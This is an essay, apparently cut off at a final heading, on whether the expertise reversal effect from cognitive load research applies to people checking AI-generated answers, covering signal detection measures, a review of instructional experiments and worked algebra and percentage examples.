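# Whether expertise reversal findings about learning transfer to verifying AI answers

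## What is the expertise reversal effect, and what does verifying an AI answer involve?

The expertise reversal effect is a finding from research on teaching that the better of two instructional methods can change as the learner's prior knowledge grows. Detailed guidance, such as a step-by-step solution, helps beginners learn. People who already know the material often gain little from the same guidance, and sometimes learn less with it than without it. Researchers have studied this pattern intensively since the mid-1990s, according to Kalyuga's (2007) review, *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*.

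AI systems now often show their reasoning along with their answers, and someone has to decide whether those answers are right. Some readers of the teaching research conclude that an expert checking an answer should see less of the reasoning than a novice should. They may be right, but the experiments behind that conclusion measured what people had learned, whereas checking requires judgment. Whether the finding applies to checking depends on what causes it and on what checking involves.

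### Working memory, schemas and a line of algebra

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, an account of learning that the psychologist John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, distinguish two kinds of memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about and can deal with only a few new elements at once. Long-term memory stores what the person already knows and has no practical limit. The limit on working memory more or less disappears when the material comes from long-term memory. In their example, a fluent reader takes in the printed word "characteristics" as one thing, while a person learning to read English has to assemble it from a row of squiggles. The fluent reader has a schema, an organised knowledge structure in long-term memory that lets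 them handle many elements as one.

Sweller and colleagues also mention a small algebra problem, which will serve here for both halves of the question. A student may receive it bare:

(a + b)/c = d. Solve for a.

Or the student may receive it as a worked example, which is a problem together with its full solution:

(a + b)/c = d  
a + b = dc (multiply both sides by c)  
a = dc − b (subtract b from both sides)

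A student who has never seen this kind of equation has to search for a solution if she isn't shown one. She tries a step, compares the result with the goal and perhaps backs up, which takes up working memory she could have used to notice how such equations work. A worked example removes the need to search, so novices can learn more from studying solved problems than from solving equivalent ones. Researchers call this the worked example effect.

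Another student has solved a hundred of these. He recognises the form and writes a = dc − b straight away. The two extra lines contain nothing new to him, but if they are on the page he will probably read them and compare them with what he would have done.

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory, and cognitive load theory originally divided it into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material relative to what the person knows. In the algebra, it is the work of keeping four letters and two operations in their proper relation. Extraneous load is demand that does not serve the goal of the task. A textbook creates it by printing the equation on one page and the reasons for each step on another, because the reader has to remember one while looking for the other. Germane load was the name for effort that goes into learning itself.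 By 2019 Sweller and colleagues had stopped treating it as a separate load, and they now use "germane" for the working memory a learner devotes to the intrinsic part of the task. Older papers therefore list three loads and newer ones two. In both versions, extraneous load uses working memory that would otherwise be available for learning.

In the theory, the reversal happens because what counts as extraneous load differs from person to person. Kalyuga describes two ways in which a mismatch between guidance and knowledge creates this load. A novice given too little guidance has to search for a solution, while a knowledgeable learner given too much has to relate the displayed steps to the steps already in memory, which uses up capacity. The extra guidance is redundant because it duplicates what this particular person already knows. Redundancy here is narrower than ordinary repetition. A recorded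 voice that reads out the text on a screen repeats it for everybody, whereas the line "multiply both sides by c" is redundant for the practised student but essential for the beginner.

The account is plausible, though much of the early support for the wider theory was indirect. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the original experiments did not try to compare load directly. Researchers used the theory to design a teaching method, then counted better learning with that method as support for the theory.

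### Full reversal and shrinking benefit

The name "expertise reversal" covers two results with different practical consequences. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices score 60 out of 100 on a test after studying worked examples and 45 after solving problems unaided. Knowledgeable students then learn by the same two methods. If they score 80 with worked examples and 90 without, the result is a full reversal, because they do worse with the method that helps novices. If they score 89 and 90, the result is a shrinking benefit, because the method that helps novices makes little or no difference to them.

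A statistician would report an interaction between teaching method and prior knowledge whether worked examples harm experts or just help them less than novices. Only the first result, a full reversal, shows that the steps did harm. Hiding an AI's reasoning from experts because it will make them worse at checking answers would require evidence of that harm. A smaller benefit would at most support hiding the reasoning to save time.

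Kalyuga sets up each comparison so that the effect for novices is positive. A negative effect for experts then indicates a reversal, while in some other comparisons the effect differs only in size. Sweller and colleagues describe how the advantage of a method that helps novices shrinks as expertise grows, then disappears, and can eventually reverse. A shrinking benefit may therefore be a stage before a full reversal, or the change may stop there.

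*Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, a 2018 article for teachers from the Chartered College of Teaching, gives examples of both. Line-by-line notes on Shakespeare helped novices but set back experienced readers, which is a full reversal. Prompts for writing a learning journal helped psychology students early in a semester but made no difference to their learning later on. According to the article, even in a full reversal the experts usually still outperform the novices under both methods, as they do in the invented figures above. The name refers to a reversal in the ranking of the methods, not to a loss of expertise.

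### Who counts as an expert

In most of the instructional studies, an "expert" is someone with what Kalyuga calls task-specific expertise, which means fluency in a narrow class of tasks rather than the broad expertise of a surgeon or a senior engineer. Such a person typically skips some or all of the intermediate steps. Kalyuga notes that by this definition even preschool children could be experts at certain tasks, such as folding paper. A fourteen-year-old who solves an equation by writing a = dc − b without the intermediate step is an expert at solving that sort of equation. Often the "experts" in an experiment are just the participants who know more than the others, or the same trainees after further practice.

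Professional expertise takes years to acquire and involves more than a stock of familiar solutions. Professionals are usually fluent at the routine tasks of their field, but an unusual question may be unfamiliar even to them. A tax lawyer who checks an AI's answer about an obscure provision has plenty of professional expertise but perhaps no ready-made schema for that problem, so the displayed steps may not be redundant for her. The classroom finding is therefore more likely to apply to professional checkers on routine questions than on hard ones, but organisations are most likely to call in a specialist for the hard ones.

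### What a checker does

Verification means judging whether a displayed answer, and the reasoning given for it, is correct. The checker sees a question and an answer, perhaps with some reasoning, and accepts or rejects. Suppose an AI system returns this:

(a + b)/c = d  
a + b = dc  
a = dc + b

The answer is wrong because of an error in the last line. A checker could find the error by following the steps. She could also ignore the steps, solve the equation herself and compare the results. Or she could substitute numbers. With b = 2, c = 3 and d = 2, the answer gives a = 8, but (8 + 2)/3 is not 2. She could then correctly reject the answer without knowing where the error is.

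Some experimenters also ask checkers to name the step at which the displayed reasoning goes wrong, which is called error localization, because a correct rejection can come from general suspicion or from an objection to a step that was fine. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked for this in an experiment where language models, rather than people, judged another model's recommendations. Of the justified rejections, 98% named the requirement that the recommendation had violated. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. If the middle line above read a − b = dc and the last line a = dc − b, the two sign errors would cancel and the answer would be correct. An experimenter has to tell checkers in advance whether such a case counts as right.

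A verdict on the answer alone has four possible outcomes. Their usual names come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions that psychologists first used to study perception. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* gives the example of a radiologist who says yes or no to whether a scan shows a tumour, which is the signal. In verification, the signal is an error in the answer, and "reject" takes the place of "yes".

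| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | Hit | Miss (over-reliance) |
| **Answer is right** | False alarm (under-reliance) | Right answer accepted |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. The textbook name for the last cell, "correct rejection", can be confusing. It means that the observer rightly said no signal was there, which in verification means accepting a correct answer.

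### Sensitivity and criterion

A checker who rejects everything catches every error and is of no use to anyone. Researchers therefore need both the hit rate H, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that turn these two rates into two separate properties of the checker:

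d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of one half gives 0, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values.

In the model behind the formulas, each answer gives the checker some impression of wrongness. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the checker rejects any answer whose impression exceeds a certain threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages. It measures how well the checker separates wrong answers from right ones, regardless of their general readiness to reject. When d′ is zero, the checker cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the neutral point between the groups. A checker with a negative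 c is more inclined to reject answers, and one with a positive c is more inclined to accept them.

The percentage of correct verdicts and the hit rate both mix the two properties. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from industrial quality control, which is similar to verification. Inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a work shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved. Remedies for a moved criterion would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling good items from bad. Similarly, if experts who saw a long chain of AI reasoning accepted more wrong answers than experts who saw a short one, they might be worse at spotting errors or just more willing to accept answers. In the second case, they would also reject fewer right answers.

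A shift of this kind can occur without a change in overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of words, with or without various forms of AI help. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people who received the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes.

The meaning of c differs between papers. Chen and colleagues count rejection as the "yes" response, as in the formulas here, so a negative c means a readiness to reject. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means a readiness to accept the AI's advice. Benk and Miller count detecting a theme as a hit, so their c does not measure readiness to reject the AI.

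d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings, but not with plain accept-or-reject verdicts. When a checker rejects every wrong answer or no right ones, z becomes infinite and the researcher has to adjust the counts. This is especially likely when each person judges only a handful of answers.

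### What gets scored

In a typical learning experiment, people study some material and then solve further problems, and their scores reflect what they learned. The student who studied the worked example might later have to solve (p − q)/r = s for p. She had no reason to doubt the example while she was studying it. In a verification experiment, the material may be wrong, it usually stays in view, and people are scored on their verdict about it. A checker who rejects a = dc + b has done what the task requires, even if she learned no algebra.

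## What did the instructional studies measure, and what did they find?

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller published the first experiments on the expertise reversal effect in 1998. The experiments included a fault-finding test, which sounds a lot like checking an answer for errors. The researchers trained technical apprentices from novices to experts in a narrow area of engineering, according to *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* (Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2017).

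The apprentices learned from electrical wiring diagrams. One group studied a diagram with explanatory text embedded in it, another group studied the diagram alone, and the researchers tested both. Everyone then went through the same intensive training, and the researchers compared the two formats again. They repeated the comparison after more training. Kalyuga describes this as the general plan of a series of studies. The tasks had to be narrow enough for people to improve noticeably within several weeks, but also allow for harder versions at each stage.

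As novices, the apprentices learned far more from the diagram with text than from the diagram alone. This advantage shrank as they trained, and by the last stage those who studied the diagram alone did better on the tests and found their material easier to learn from.

Kalyuga's review expresses these results as effect sizes:

d = (mean score with text − mean score without text) / standard deviation

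A d of 1 means the two groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean. This d differs from the d′ of signal detection theory.

On a test of how the circuits operate and how to troubleshoot them, the effect of adding text to the diagram was d = 1.67 for novices and d = −0.44 after training. On the fault-finding test, it was 1.89 for novices and −0.88 after training. If the fault-finding scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with the text did better than about 97% of novices without it. After training, the average apprentice with only the diagram did better than about 81% of those with the text.

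Both pairs of numbers fit the pattern of a full reversal, but the evidence that the text did harm is stronger for fault-finding. Kalyuga lists 30 people in the later comparison. If they were split evenly between the two formats, a rough 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 0.3 for operation and troubleshooting, which includes zero, and from about −1.6 to −0.1 for fault-finding. The plan was to follow the same apprentices as they improved, but the novice comparison had only 17 people, so the two comparisons cannot have involved exactly the same group.

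The tasks also became harder across the stages, which complicates comparisons between them. This probably does not explain the reversal, because explanations are ordinarily more useful for harder circuits.

### Faults in circuits and faults in explanations

Kalyuga reports the fault-finding scores without describing the test items, but an invented example can show what this kind of task requires. A motor runs only while someone holds down the start button. In a common type of starter circuit, an extra contact should close when the motor starts and keep the current flowing after the button is released, so someone who understands the circuit will suspect that contact.

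The text in a study diagram might have told an apprentice what a contact was for. That statement would have been true, and he would not have been asked to judge it. He studied the text before the tests, and what he learned from it could affect his search for the fault, but he never searched the text itself.

The 1998 experiments could not measure d′ or c for judging explanations because they included no false explanations. To test verification, the researchers would have had to put false sentences, such as "this contact opens when the motor starts", into some of the diagrams and ask apprentices which explanations to reject. An apprentice who could trace every faulty contact might still fail to notice that this sentence is false.

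These findings have some bearing on checking. To find a fault, a person has to compare what a circuit does with what it should do, and a checker might make the same comparison to test a claim about the circuit. If studying redundant text left trained apprentices with a poorer understanding of the circuit, they would probably be worse at judging claims about it later. An employer could take that as a reason to train inspectors on diagrams without text. The experiment is little help with the separate decision of whether an inspector should see an AI's reasoning while judging it.

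### Narrated diagrams and worked examples

The same researchers then tested other kinds of guidance. In a 2000 study, people learned to use a type of diagram from mechanical engineering. Some saw an animated diagram while a narrator explained it, and others saw only a diagram. The narration helped novices (effect size 1.18), but its advantage gradually disappeared over several training sessions, and the diagram-only group eventually did better (−0.62).

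Two papers from 2001 concern worked examples, which look more like an AI's displayed reasoning. Two experiments compared studying worked examples with solving problems. Trainees learned to write programs that control relay circuits in one, and switching equations, which describe such circuits in symbols, in the other. A third experiment also used switching equations but compared worked examples with exploration, in which learners designed their own circuits on screen and then wrote the equations for them.

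The figures below come from Kalyuga. A positive number favours the method named first.

| Study and test | Methods compared | Novices | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, operation and troubleshooting | Diagram with text or diagram alone | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| 1998, fault-finding | Diagram with text or diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| 2000, mechanical engineering diagrams | Diagram with narration or diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
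| 2001, programs for relay circuits | Worked examples or problem solving | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 2001, switching equations | Worked examples or problem solving | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| 2001, switching equations | Worked examples or exploration | 0.69 | −0.33 |

The three experiments with worked examples produced three different patterns. For relay-circuit programs, the benefit of worked examples shrank with training, but trained people still scored slightly higher with them. When worked examples were compared with exploration, their initial advantage reversed fully, and exploration was better after training. In the remaining experiment, Kalyuga reports no initial difference between worked examples and problem solving, and attributes this to the trainees' having some familiarity with the subject already. After training, problem solving worked better for the more complex equations.

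That explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result. It also shows that the labels are relative, since the "novices" in one experiment may know as much as the partly trained people in another.

The group without worked examples instead spent its study time solving problems or designing circuits, and this practice could easily help someone who already knows the basics. A checker who sees an AI's answer without its reasoning might solve the problem herself, but she might just as well glance at the answer and accept it. Hiding the reasoning therefore reproduces only part of that group's condition, because it removes the explanation without ensuring that the checker practises.

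A study by van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer (2008) kept the activity the same and varied how much the examples explained. According to Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, one kind of example gave only the steps of the solution, while the other also gave the reason for each step. Students studied one kind first, then either the same kind or the other. At first, students did equally well with either kind. After two sessions of practice, students who had switched from examples with reasons to examples without them did better than students who had kept the reasons throughout. An interface designer faces a similar choice when deciding whether an AI should justify each step. However, the study measured learning rather than verification, and its examples were correct.

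### How often did the benefit reverse?

Kalyuga's review tabulates results from many research groups, and 48 rows of the table give an effect size for both novices and experts. In 39 of those rows, the method that produced higher scores among novices produced lower scores among experts. In eight, the benefit was smaller for experts than for novices, or was zero. The remaining row is the experiment on switching equations, in which novices had no advantage.

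The signs of the effect sizes suggest that full reversal is the usual result and a shrinking benefit is the exception, but a negative value can arise by chance. Kalyuga's text describes the difference between methods for experts as absent or not statistically significant in at least 11 of the 39 rows. For example, Tuovinen and Sweller (1999) taught people to use a database program through worked examples or exploration. The table lists −0.31 for the more knowledgeable students, but the text reports no difference between the methods. In Calisir and Gurel (2003), the effect size for knowledgeable students was −0.90 for one form of hypertext compared with linear text, as large as the fault-finding result, but the table lists only ten such students and the difference was not significant.

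Therefore, at most 28 rows could each show alone that the method harmed experts. The true number is probably lower, because Kalyuga does not give a separate significance test for every row. The other 11 rows don't show that the extra guidance was harmless, since ten students are too few to settle the question either way.

The rows are more persuasive together than individually. If the choice of method made no difference to experts, about half of their effect sizes would fall below zero by chance. Of the 48 effect sizes, 40 are below zero, five are above and three are at zero. They can't be treated as 48 independent coin tosses, because a single study of lecture aids by Lambiotte and Dansereau (1992) supplies four of them, and Kalyuga chose the studies for their relevance to the effect. Even so, chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

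Reviewers sometimes disagree about which pattern a study produced. The Chartered College of Teaching reports that prompts for a learning journal stopped helping psychology students. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, describing what appears to be the same study (Nückles and colleagues, 2010), report that the prompts' advantage had reversed by the end.

### Different guidance, different experts

Much of the table does not compare more information with less. For example, Yeung and colleagues (1998) gave readers the same definitions of a text's unfamiliar words, either directly above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words (effect size 0.30), while university students did better with the glossary (−0.53). If this result carried over to checking AI answers, it would support moving the AI's explanation to a place where the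 expert can consult it, rather than removing it.

Eight more rows compare studying a worked procedure with imagining it, and the more knowledgeable learners generally did better when they imagined it. Another row compares how long students spent on animated and static pictures, which is not a measure of learning. The other outcomes are mostly tests of recall, comprehension, or transfer, which means applying what one has learned to new problems. None of the tests Kalyuga describes required people to decide whether the instructional material was correct.

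The studies also differ in whom they counted as experts. Leahy and Sweller (2005) taught primary school pupils to read a bus timetable and, in a second experiment, temperature graphs. The same children served as novices and then, two weeks later, as relative experts. In a study by Ginns and colleagues (2003), the novices were university students learning HTML, the code behind web pages, and the more knowledgeable group were secondary school students learning geometry. The two groups differed in age and subject as well as in knowledge, so the study cannot isolate the effect of knowledge.

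Most of the studies in the review compared people who already differed in knowledge, and those who knew more may also have been more able or more interested. Rey and Fischer (2013), whose work Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller summarise, dealt with this problem by randomly assigning students to be "novices" or "experts" in statistical data analysis and giving the experts extra examples and illustrations during the experiment. The experts did better without additional written explanations, while the novices gained more from having them. Random assignment makes it much more likely that knowledge itself caused this difference, but the experts had only the very limited expertise they acquired during the experiment.

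Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller expect larger differences in expertise to produce full reversals and smaller ones to produce shrinking benefits. If so, professionals with years of experience should show the effect more strongly than students with an hour or a few weeks of training, at least on tasks the professionals know well. But a researcher who finds only a shrinking benefit can always reply that the experts weren't expert enough, so a proper test would require deciding beforehand how much knowledge should be enough for a full reversal.

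### The 2025 meta-analysis

*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of a larger collection of studies. The figures here come from a blog post for teachers, Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, not from the meta-analysis itself.

According to that account, the team found 60 relevant studies with 176 effect sizes and nearly 6,000 participants. Students with low prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support than from teaching with little (d = 0.505). Students with high prior knowledge learned more with little support (d = −0.428). If scores are normally distributed, the average high-knowledge student given little support did better than about two thirds of the high-knowledge students given a lot.

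The negative average is the best evidence that knowledgeable students, on average, learn less under heavy guidance. If guidance only became less helpful as students knew more, the average would have been near zero or above. The post gives no confidence interval, but with that many participants, chance alone is unlikely to explain an average of this size. Some studies may still have found clear harm while others found none.

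As a rough comparison, the 48 rows of the 2007 table average about 0.80 for novices and −0.46 for experts, unweighted by study size. The newer figure for novices is much smaller, while the one for experts is almost the same. Part of the drop may be because Kalyuga ordered each comparison to make the novices' result positive, which raises their average. The fault-finding result of −0.88 is about twice the expert average in either collection, so it is not typical.

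Learning & the Brain also reports that the effect was strongest in higher education and that few studies covered primary schools. Professional checkers are closer in age and education to university students than to children, which slightly favours applying the finding to them. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities, so an organisation whose staff check AI answers about contracts or historical sources has less reason to expect a reversal than one whose staff check circuit designs. In both cases, the difference between learning and judging makes a reversal less certain.

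According to the post, neither prior knowledge nor support has a natural cut-off. Researchers divide students into low and high groups, but teachers meet students at every point in between.

### Complex material and other kinds of question

The largest disadvantage for experts in Kalyuga's table comes from Lee and colleagues (2006), who taught middle-school pupils how the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas depend on one another. A computer simulation showed these quantities as words and numbers, and one version added pictures, such as a burner for temperature and weights for pressure. When the material involved two of the quantities at a time, the pictures helped pupils with little science knowledge (1.60) and hindered those with more (−1.39). When it involved all three at once, the pictures helped both groups, so the reversal did not appear.

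Kalyuga attributes this to the harder material being too demanding for everybody. But greater complexity does not always remove the effect. In Leahy and Sweller's experiments with timetables and graphs, the experts' disadvantage from studying instead of imagining was larger for the more complex material (−0.80 against −0.37 in the first experiment and −0.79 against −0.45 in the second). The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on whether experts can still manage the task from memory. Pupils who knew how to read a timetable could still read a complicated one, whereas three changing gas quantities may have been too many even for the better-informed pupils.

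If that is right, even an expert would need the written steps once a question became hard enough. But nobody has an independent measure of when material becomes too complex for a given expert, so one can usually tell only from the result.

In *Rethinking pre-training*, an experiment with 136 university students, Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues (2025) gave students a glossary and concept maps, which are diagrams of how ideas relate, before asking them to solve problems. According to the expertise reversal effect, this preparation should have been redundant for students who already knew more, and so increased their extraneous load. Instead, it reduced extraneous load for students at every level of knowledge.

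This conflicts with the 1998 ratings, in which trained apprentices found the diagrams with text harder to process. The timing may explain the difference, because Gorbunova and colleagues' students received the help before starting the problems and did not have to read it while solving them. Their finding also concerns load, not how much the students learned. People can find a task easier without learning more from it, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the expected rise in load than against the reversal in test scores.

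Even among learning outcomes, the better format can depend on the type of test question. McNamara and colleagues (1996) gave readers either a sparse version of a science text or a fuller one with added explanations to clarify the connections between its statements. Some questions required readers to solve problems, link separate parts of the text, or combine the text with outside knowledge. On these, readers who knew little about the subject did better after the fuller version, and knowledgeable readers did better after the sparse one. Both groups did better after the fuller version on questions about what the text had stated. Kalyuga's review gives no effect sizes for this study because the original paper did not provide enough data to calculate them.

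Someone checking an AI's argument needs to know exactly what each step claims and whether it follows from the one before. McNamara and colleagues' knowledgeable readers would have done the first task better with the full text and the second better with the sparse text.

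## Does the reason that guidance hurts knowledgeable learners apply to people who check?

Kalyuga's review mentions four possible reasons why guidance holds back people who already know the material. Comparing the guidance with their own knowledge may use up working memory. The method shown may conflict with the one they would have used. A full explanation may leave them less to work out for themselves, so they learn less. They may also lose motivation. More than one reason could apply in the same experiment, and a test score rarely shows which, since all four lower it. Among people who check answers, the four should lead to different mistakes.

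### Comparing a solution with one's own

Cognitive load theorists explain this harm mainly in terms of working memory. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller explain that a knowledgeable student who studies a worked example has to compare it with the solution she already knows, which takes up working memory. Learners' ratings of difficulty in the 1998 experiments and some later ones support this account.

An expert who checks an AI's answer compares it with the solution she already knows, as a knowledgeable learner does with guidance. This comparison is a distraction in a lesson, but it is what checking requires.

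The difference matters because whether load is extraneous depends on the goal. In Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller's test, load is extraneous if a teacher could reduce the number of elements a student must process together without changing what the student learns. The equivalent test for a checker is whether a designer could reduce that number without changing what she verifies. A student who already knows how to clear a fraction learns just as much if the teacher deletes the line that shows it. But if the designer of an AI system deletes that line, the checker can no longer tell whether the AI cleared the fraction correctly, although she may still be able to judge whether the final answer is right.

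The argument that redundant steps burden experts therefore doesn't apply unchanged to checking. But calling the load necessary doesn't reduce it. Working memory has the same limit whether someone is learning or checking, and necessary work can overload it too.

Some of what an AI displays is also useless to a checker. Suppose an AI system reports that 391 is not a prime number because it equals 17 × 23, and adds a page on how it searched for the factors. The checker can multiply 17 by 23 and accept the answer. She doesn't need the page, a definition of prime numbers, or a restatement of her question. No error in this material could change her verdict, so reading it is extraneous load by a checker's standard as well as a learner's.

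Whether material a checker already knows does harm depends partly on whether she can ignore it. Kalyuga expects more interference when knowledgeable learners cannot avoid processing what they already know. Narration is hard to ignore, but a reader can skip a printed paragraph. However, a checker who has to vouch for the reasoning as well as the answer has reason to read every paragraph, because any she skips could contain an error.

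The theory also limits how often overload should occur. According to Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, extraneous load may not matter when the task demands little of working memory, because the total load still fits. They point out that one of the relay-circuit studies found no significant difference between worked examples and problem solving for simple material. Expertise reduces the demand on working memory, so an expert checking an easy answer should have capacity to spare. Redundant steps would slow her down but probably wouldn't make her less accurate.

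Overload could cause mistakes only if the answer contained steps that experts already know and was still demanding as a whole, as a long financial model might be. Even then, experts should be able to spot a line that is false on its own, since they only have to compare it with something they know. They are more likely to miss an error that appears only when they hold two distant lines in mind together, such as a figure that the AI introduces as monthly and later uses as annual. If overload is the cause, long displays should lower experts' sensitivity (d′) mainly for errors of this kind. Overload gives no particular reason to expect a change in response bias (c).

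### The same six steps as a lesson and as an item to check

A shop raises the price of a coat by 20%, then takes 20% off the new price. The coat now costs £144. What did it cost originally? A worked solution might run as follows:

1. Call the original price p.
2. After the rise, the coat costs 1.2p.
3. The discount applies to the new price, so the coat then costs 0.8 × 1.2p.
4. 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96.
5. So 0.96p = 144.
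6. p = 144 ÷ 0.96 = 150.

| Step | For a beginner in a lesson | For a practised student in a lesson | For a practised person checking an AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives her a symbol to work with | Adds nothing | Leaves almost no room for error |
| 2 | Shows how to write a rise as a multiplication | Adds nothing | Could be wrong, for example 0.2p |
| 3 | Shows that the two percentages apply to different amounts | Repeats the idea he would have used | Could be wrong in a tempting way |
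| 4 | Saves her some arithmetic | Adds nothing | Could contain a slip |
| 5 | Connects the calculation to the price in the question | Adds nothing | Could use the wrong price |
| 6 | Completes the method | Confirms the answer he expected | States the answer she has to accept or reject |

A teacher could delete the first five steps for the practised student without much loss. The checker would also lose almost nothing without step 1, but deleting step 3 could hide an error. Suppose the AI had instead written that a 20% rise and a 20% discount cancel out, so the coat originally cost £144. Step 3 would then be the most useful line for finding the error.

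Guidance is redundant when it repeats what a person already knows, and a false statement can't do that. Learners can normally assume that a lesson is correct, so whether a step is redundant depends only on what they already know. When someone checks an AI answer, it also depends on whether the step is correct, which the checker does not yet know.

If one in twenty of an AI's six-step solutions contains a single error, equally likely to fall at any step, then a given step is correct 119 times out of 120. An expert who already knows how discounts work would usually lose nothing by skipping step 3, but she can't tell beforehand when it contains the error. A designer who hid every step she could have written herself would also hide the errors she was best able to recognise.

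The checker can also test the coat answer by working forward from it. She can start from £150, add 20% to get £180, and take off 20% to get £144. If the AI's answer were £144, the same test would give £138.24, and she would reject the answer. The test takes a few seconds and catches any error that changes the answer, so the steps matter little if she only has to judge the answer. They matter more when no quick test exists, as with a legal opinion or a forecast, or when she has to judge the reasoning.

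### Experts who meet unfamiliar steps

The practised checker already knew how to solve the coat problem, but many people who check AI answers will face questions they could not easily have answered themselves, like the tax lawyer with her obscure provision. Even a professor may be a novice when an answer is hard enough, and then its steps are not redundant for her.

A person checking an AI's answer will often be an expert on some lines and a novice on others. A statistician who reviews an AI's analysis of a drug trial may need no explanation of the significance test but a detailed one of how the body breaks down the drug. Kalyuga's ideal is for people to rely on their own knowledge for the familiar parts of a task and on outside guidance for the unfamiliar parts. A setting that gives experts short reasoning and novices long reasoning would not achieve this, because the statistician needs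 different amounts of detail within one answer.

Unfamiliar steps also raise a problem that students rarely face. A beginner can adopt the method in a worked example because it is correct. The statistician can follow the AI's explanation of how the body breaks down the drug but knows too little about the subject to tell whether it is true. She would need another test, such as looking up the source or asking a pharmacologist. Instructional research supports giving novices more guidance, but applying that advice to checking is no safer than applying the advice to give experts less. More explanation could help a novice find a contradiction, but it could also persuade her that a wrong answer is right.

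### When the expert would have used another method

Kalyuga takes the idea of conflicting methods from Mayer (1989). An expert's refined understanding of a subject may not match the one in the teaching materials, and the effort of reconciling the two burdens a learner. When someone is checking an answer, though, such a mismatch may be the first sign of an error.

A conflict between the AI's method and the checker's may also be a false alarm. The practised checker would probably divide £144 by 0.96. An AI could instead undo the changes one at a time, dividing £144 by 0.8 to get £180 and then £180 by 1.2 to get £150. Both methods are correct. In a harder problem, an expert might mistake an unusual method for a wrong one and reject a right answer. If conflict between methods hurts experts, under-reliance should increase mainly on correct answers that the AI reached by a method the expert would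 not have chosen, a pattern that overload would not produce.

Experts and AI systems may also differ in how finely they divide their reasoning. In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) asked medical students and internists to explain the disease process behind a case of heart infection. One fourth-year student produced 42 propositions and tried to account for almost every symptom, while an internist with 11 years' experience produced ten. Schmidt and Boshuizen argue that, with practice, doctors pack detailed biomedical knowledge into a few broad concepts, a change they call encapsulation. If an AI spelled out every causal link, its reasoning would look more like the student's explanation, and the internist would have to translate it into her terms before comparing it with her own explanation. She might therefore prefer a shorter version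 even if she intended to check every claim.

An expert's own method can also be wrong. Kalyuga observes that people sometimes fall back on mistaken but well-established ideas because this takes less effort than reasoning from scratch. A checker who does this will confidently reject a correct answer if she sees only the answer. Seeing the AI's steps gives her a chance to discover her mistake.

### Working it out for oneself

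Some of the harm to knowledgeable learners may have little to do with overload. McNamara and colleagues found that knowledgeable readers did better on some questions after reading a sparse text, and thought these readers had processed it more actively. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller describe the related generation effect, in which people remember an answer better if they produce it than if they read it. In a typical experiment, one group might read the pair "hot – cold" while another sees "hot – c" and must complete the second word.

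Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller tested both effects in two geometry experiments in 2015. Novices learned more about solving problems by studying worked examples, but they learned simple formulas better by generating them. Students with more knowledge did better by generating in both cases. The researchers' explanation is that expertise had made all the material simple for these students. If so, their working memory was probably not under much strain, and the benefit of producing answers themselves explains their results at least as well as strain does.

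A person can judge an AI's answer correctly even if she learns nothing lasting from it. An engineer who correctly rejects a faulty design this afternoon is still right even if she has forgotten the AI's reasoning by tomorrow. Any part of the expertise reversal effect that comes from missed opportunities to learn therefore doesn't affect the accuracy of that day's verdict.

People who only read solutions may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge them, which could affect their later verdicts. *Tool and Trainer?*, a 2025 study of predictive AI in cancer diagnosis, separates performance with AI available from performance without it after a period of use. It points out that novices may gain most from the AI while it is present and also have the most to lose, because they have yet to build their own expertise. An employer worried about this could hide the reasoning on some cases for practice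 and still show it when the verdict matters.

Passive reading could also do harm immediately by making a checker less vigilant. Someone who passively accepts a series of correct steps may accept a false one too. Over-reliance would then increase and false alarms might fall, so c would rise even if d′ did not change. Hiding the steps would help only if the checker then worked on the problem herself.

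Kalyuga discusses motivation in only one sentence, which says that load from badly matched guidance may discourage learners and so strengthen the effect. In this account, low motivation adds to the harm from overload but is not a separate explanation for the reversal. A discouraged checker would probably skim and become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether she also accepted more answers would depend on whether accepting or rejecting was easier, and in many workplaces accepting is easier because a rejection needs a reason. But a student in an experiment has much less at stake than an engineer who signs off a bridge, so results about students' motivation are an especially weak guide here.

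### Learning and immediate accuracy in a nutrition quiz

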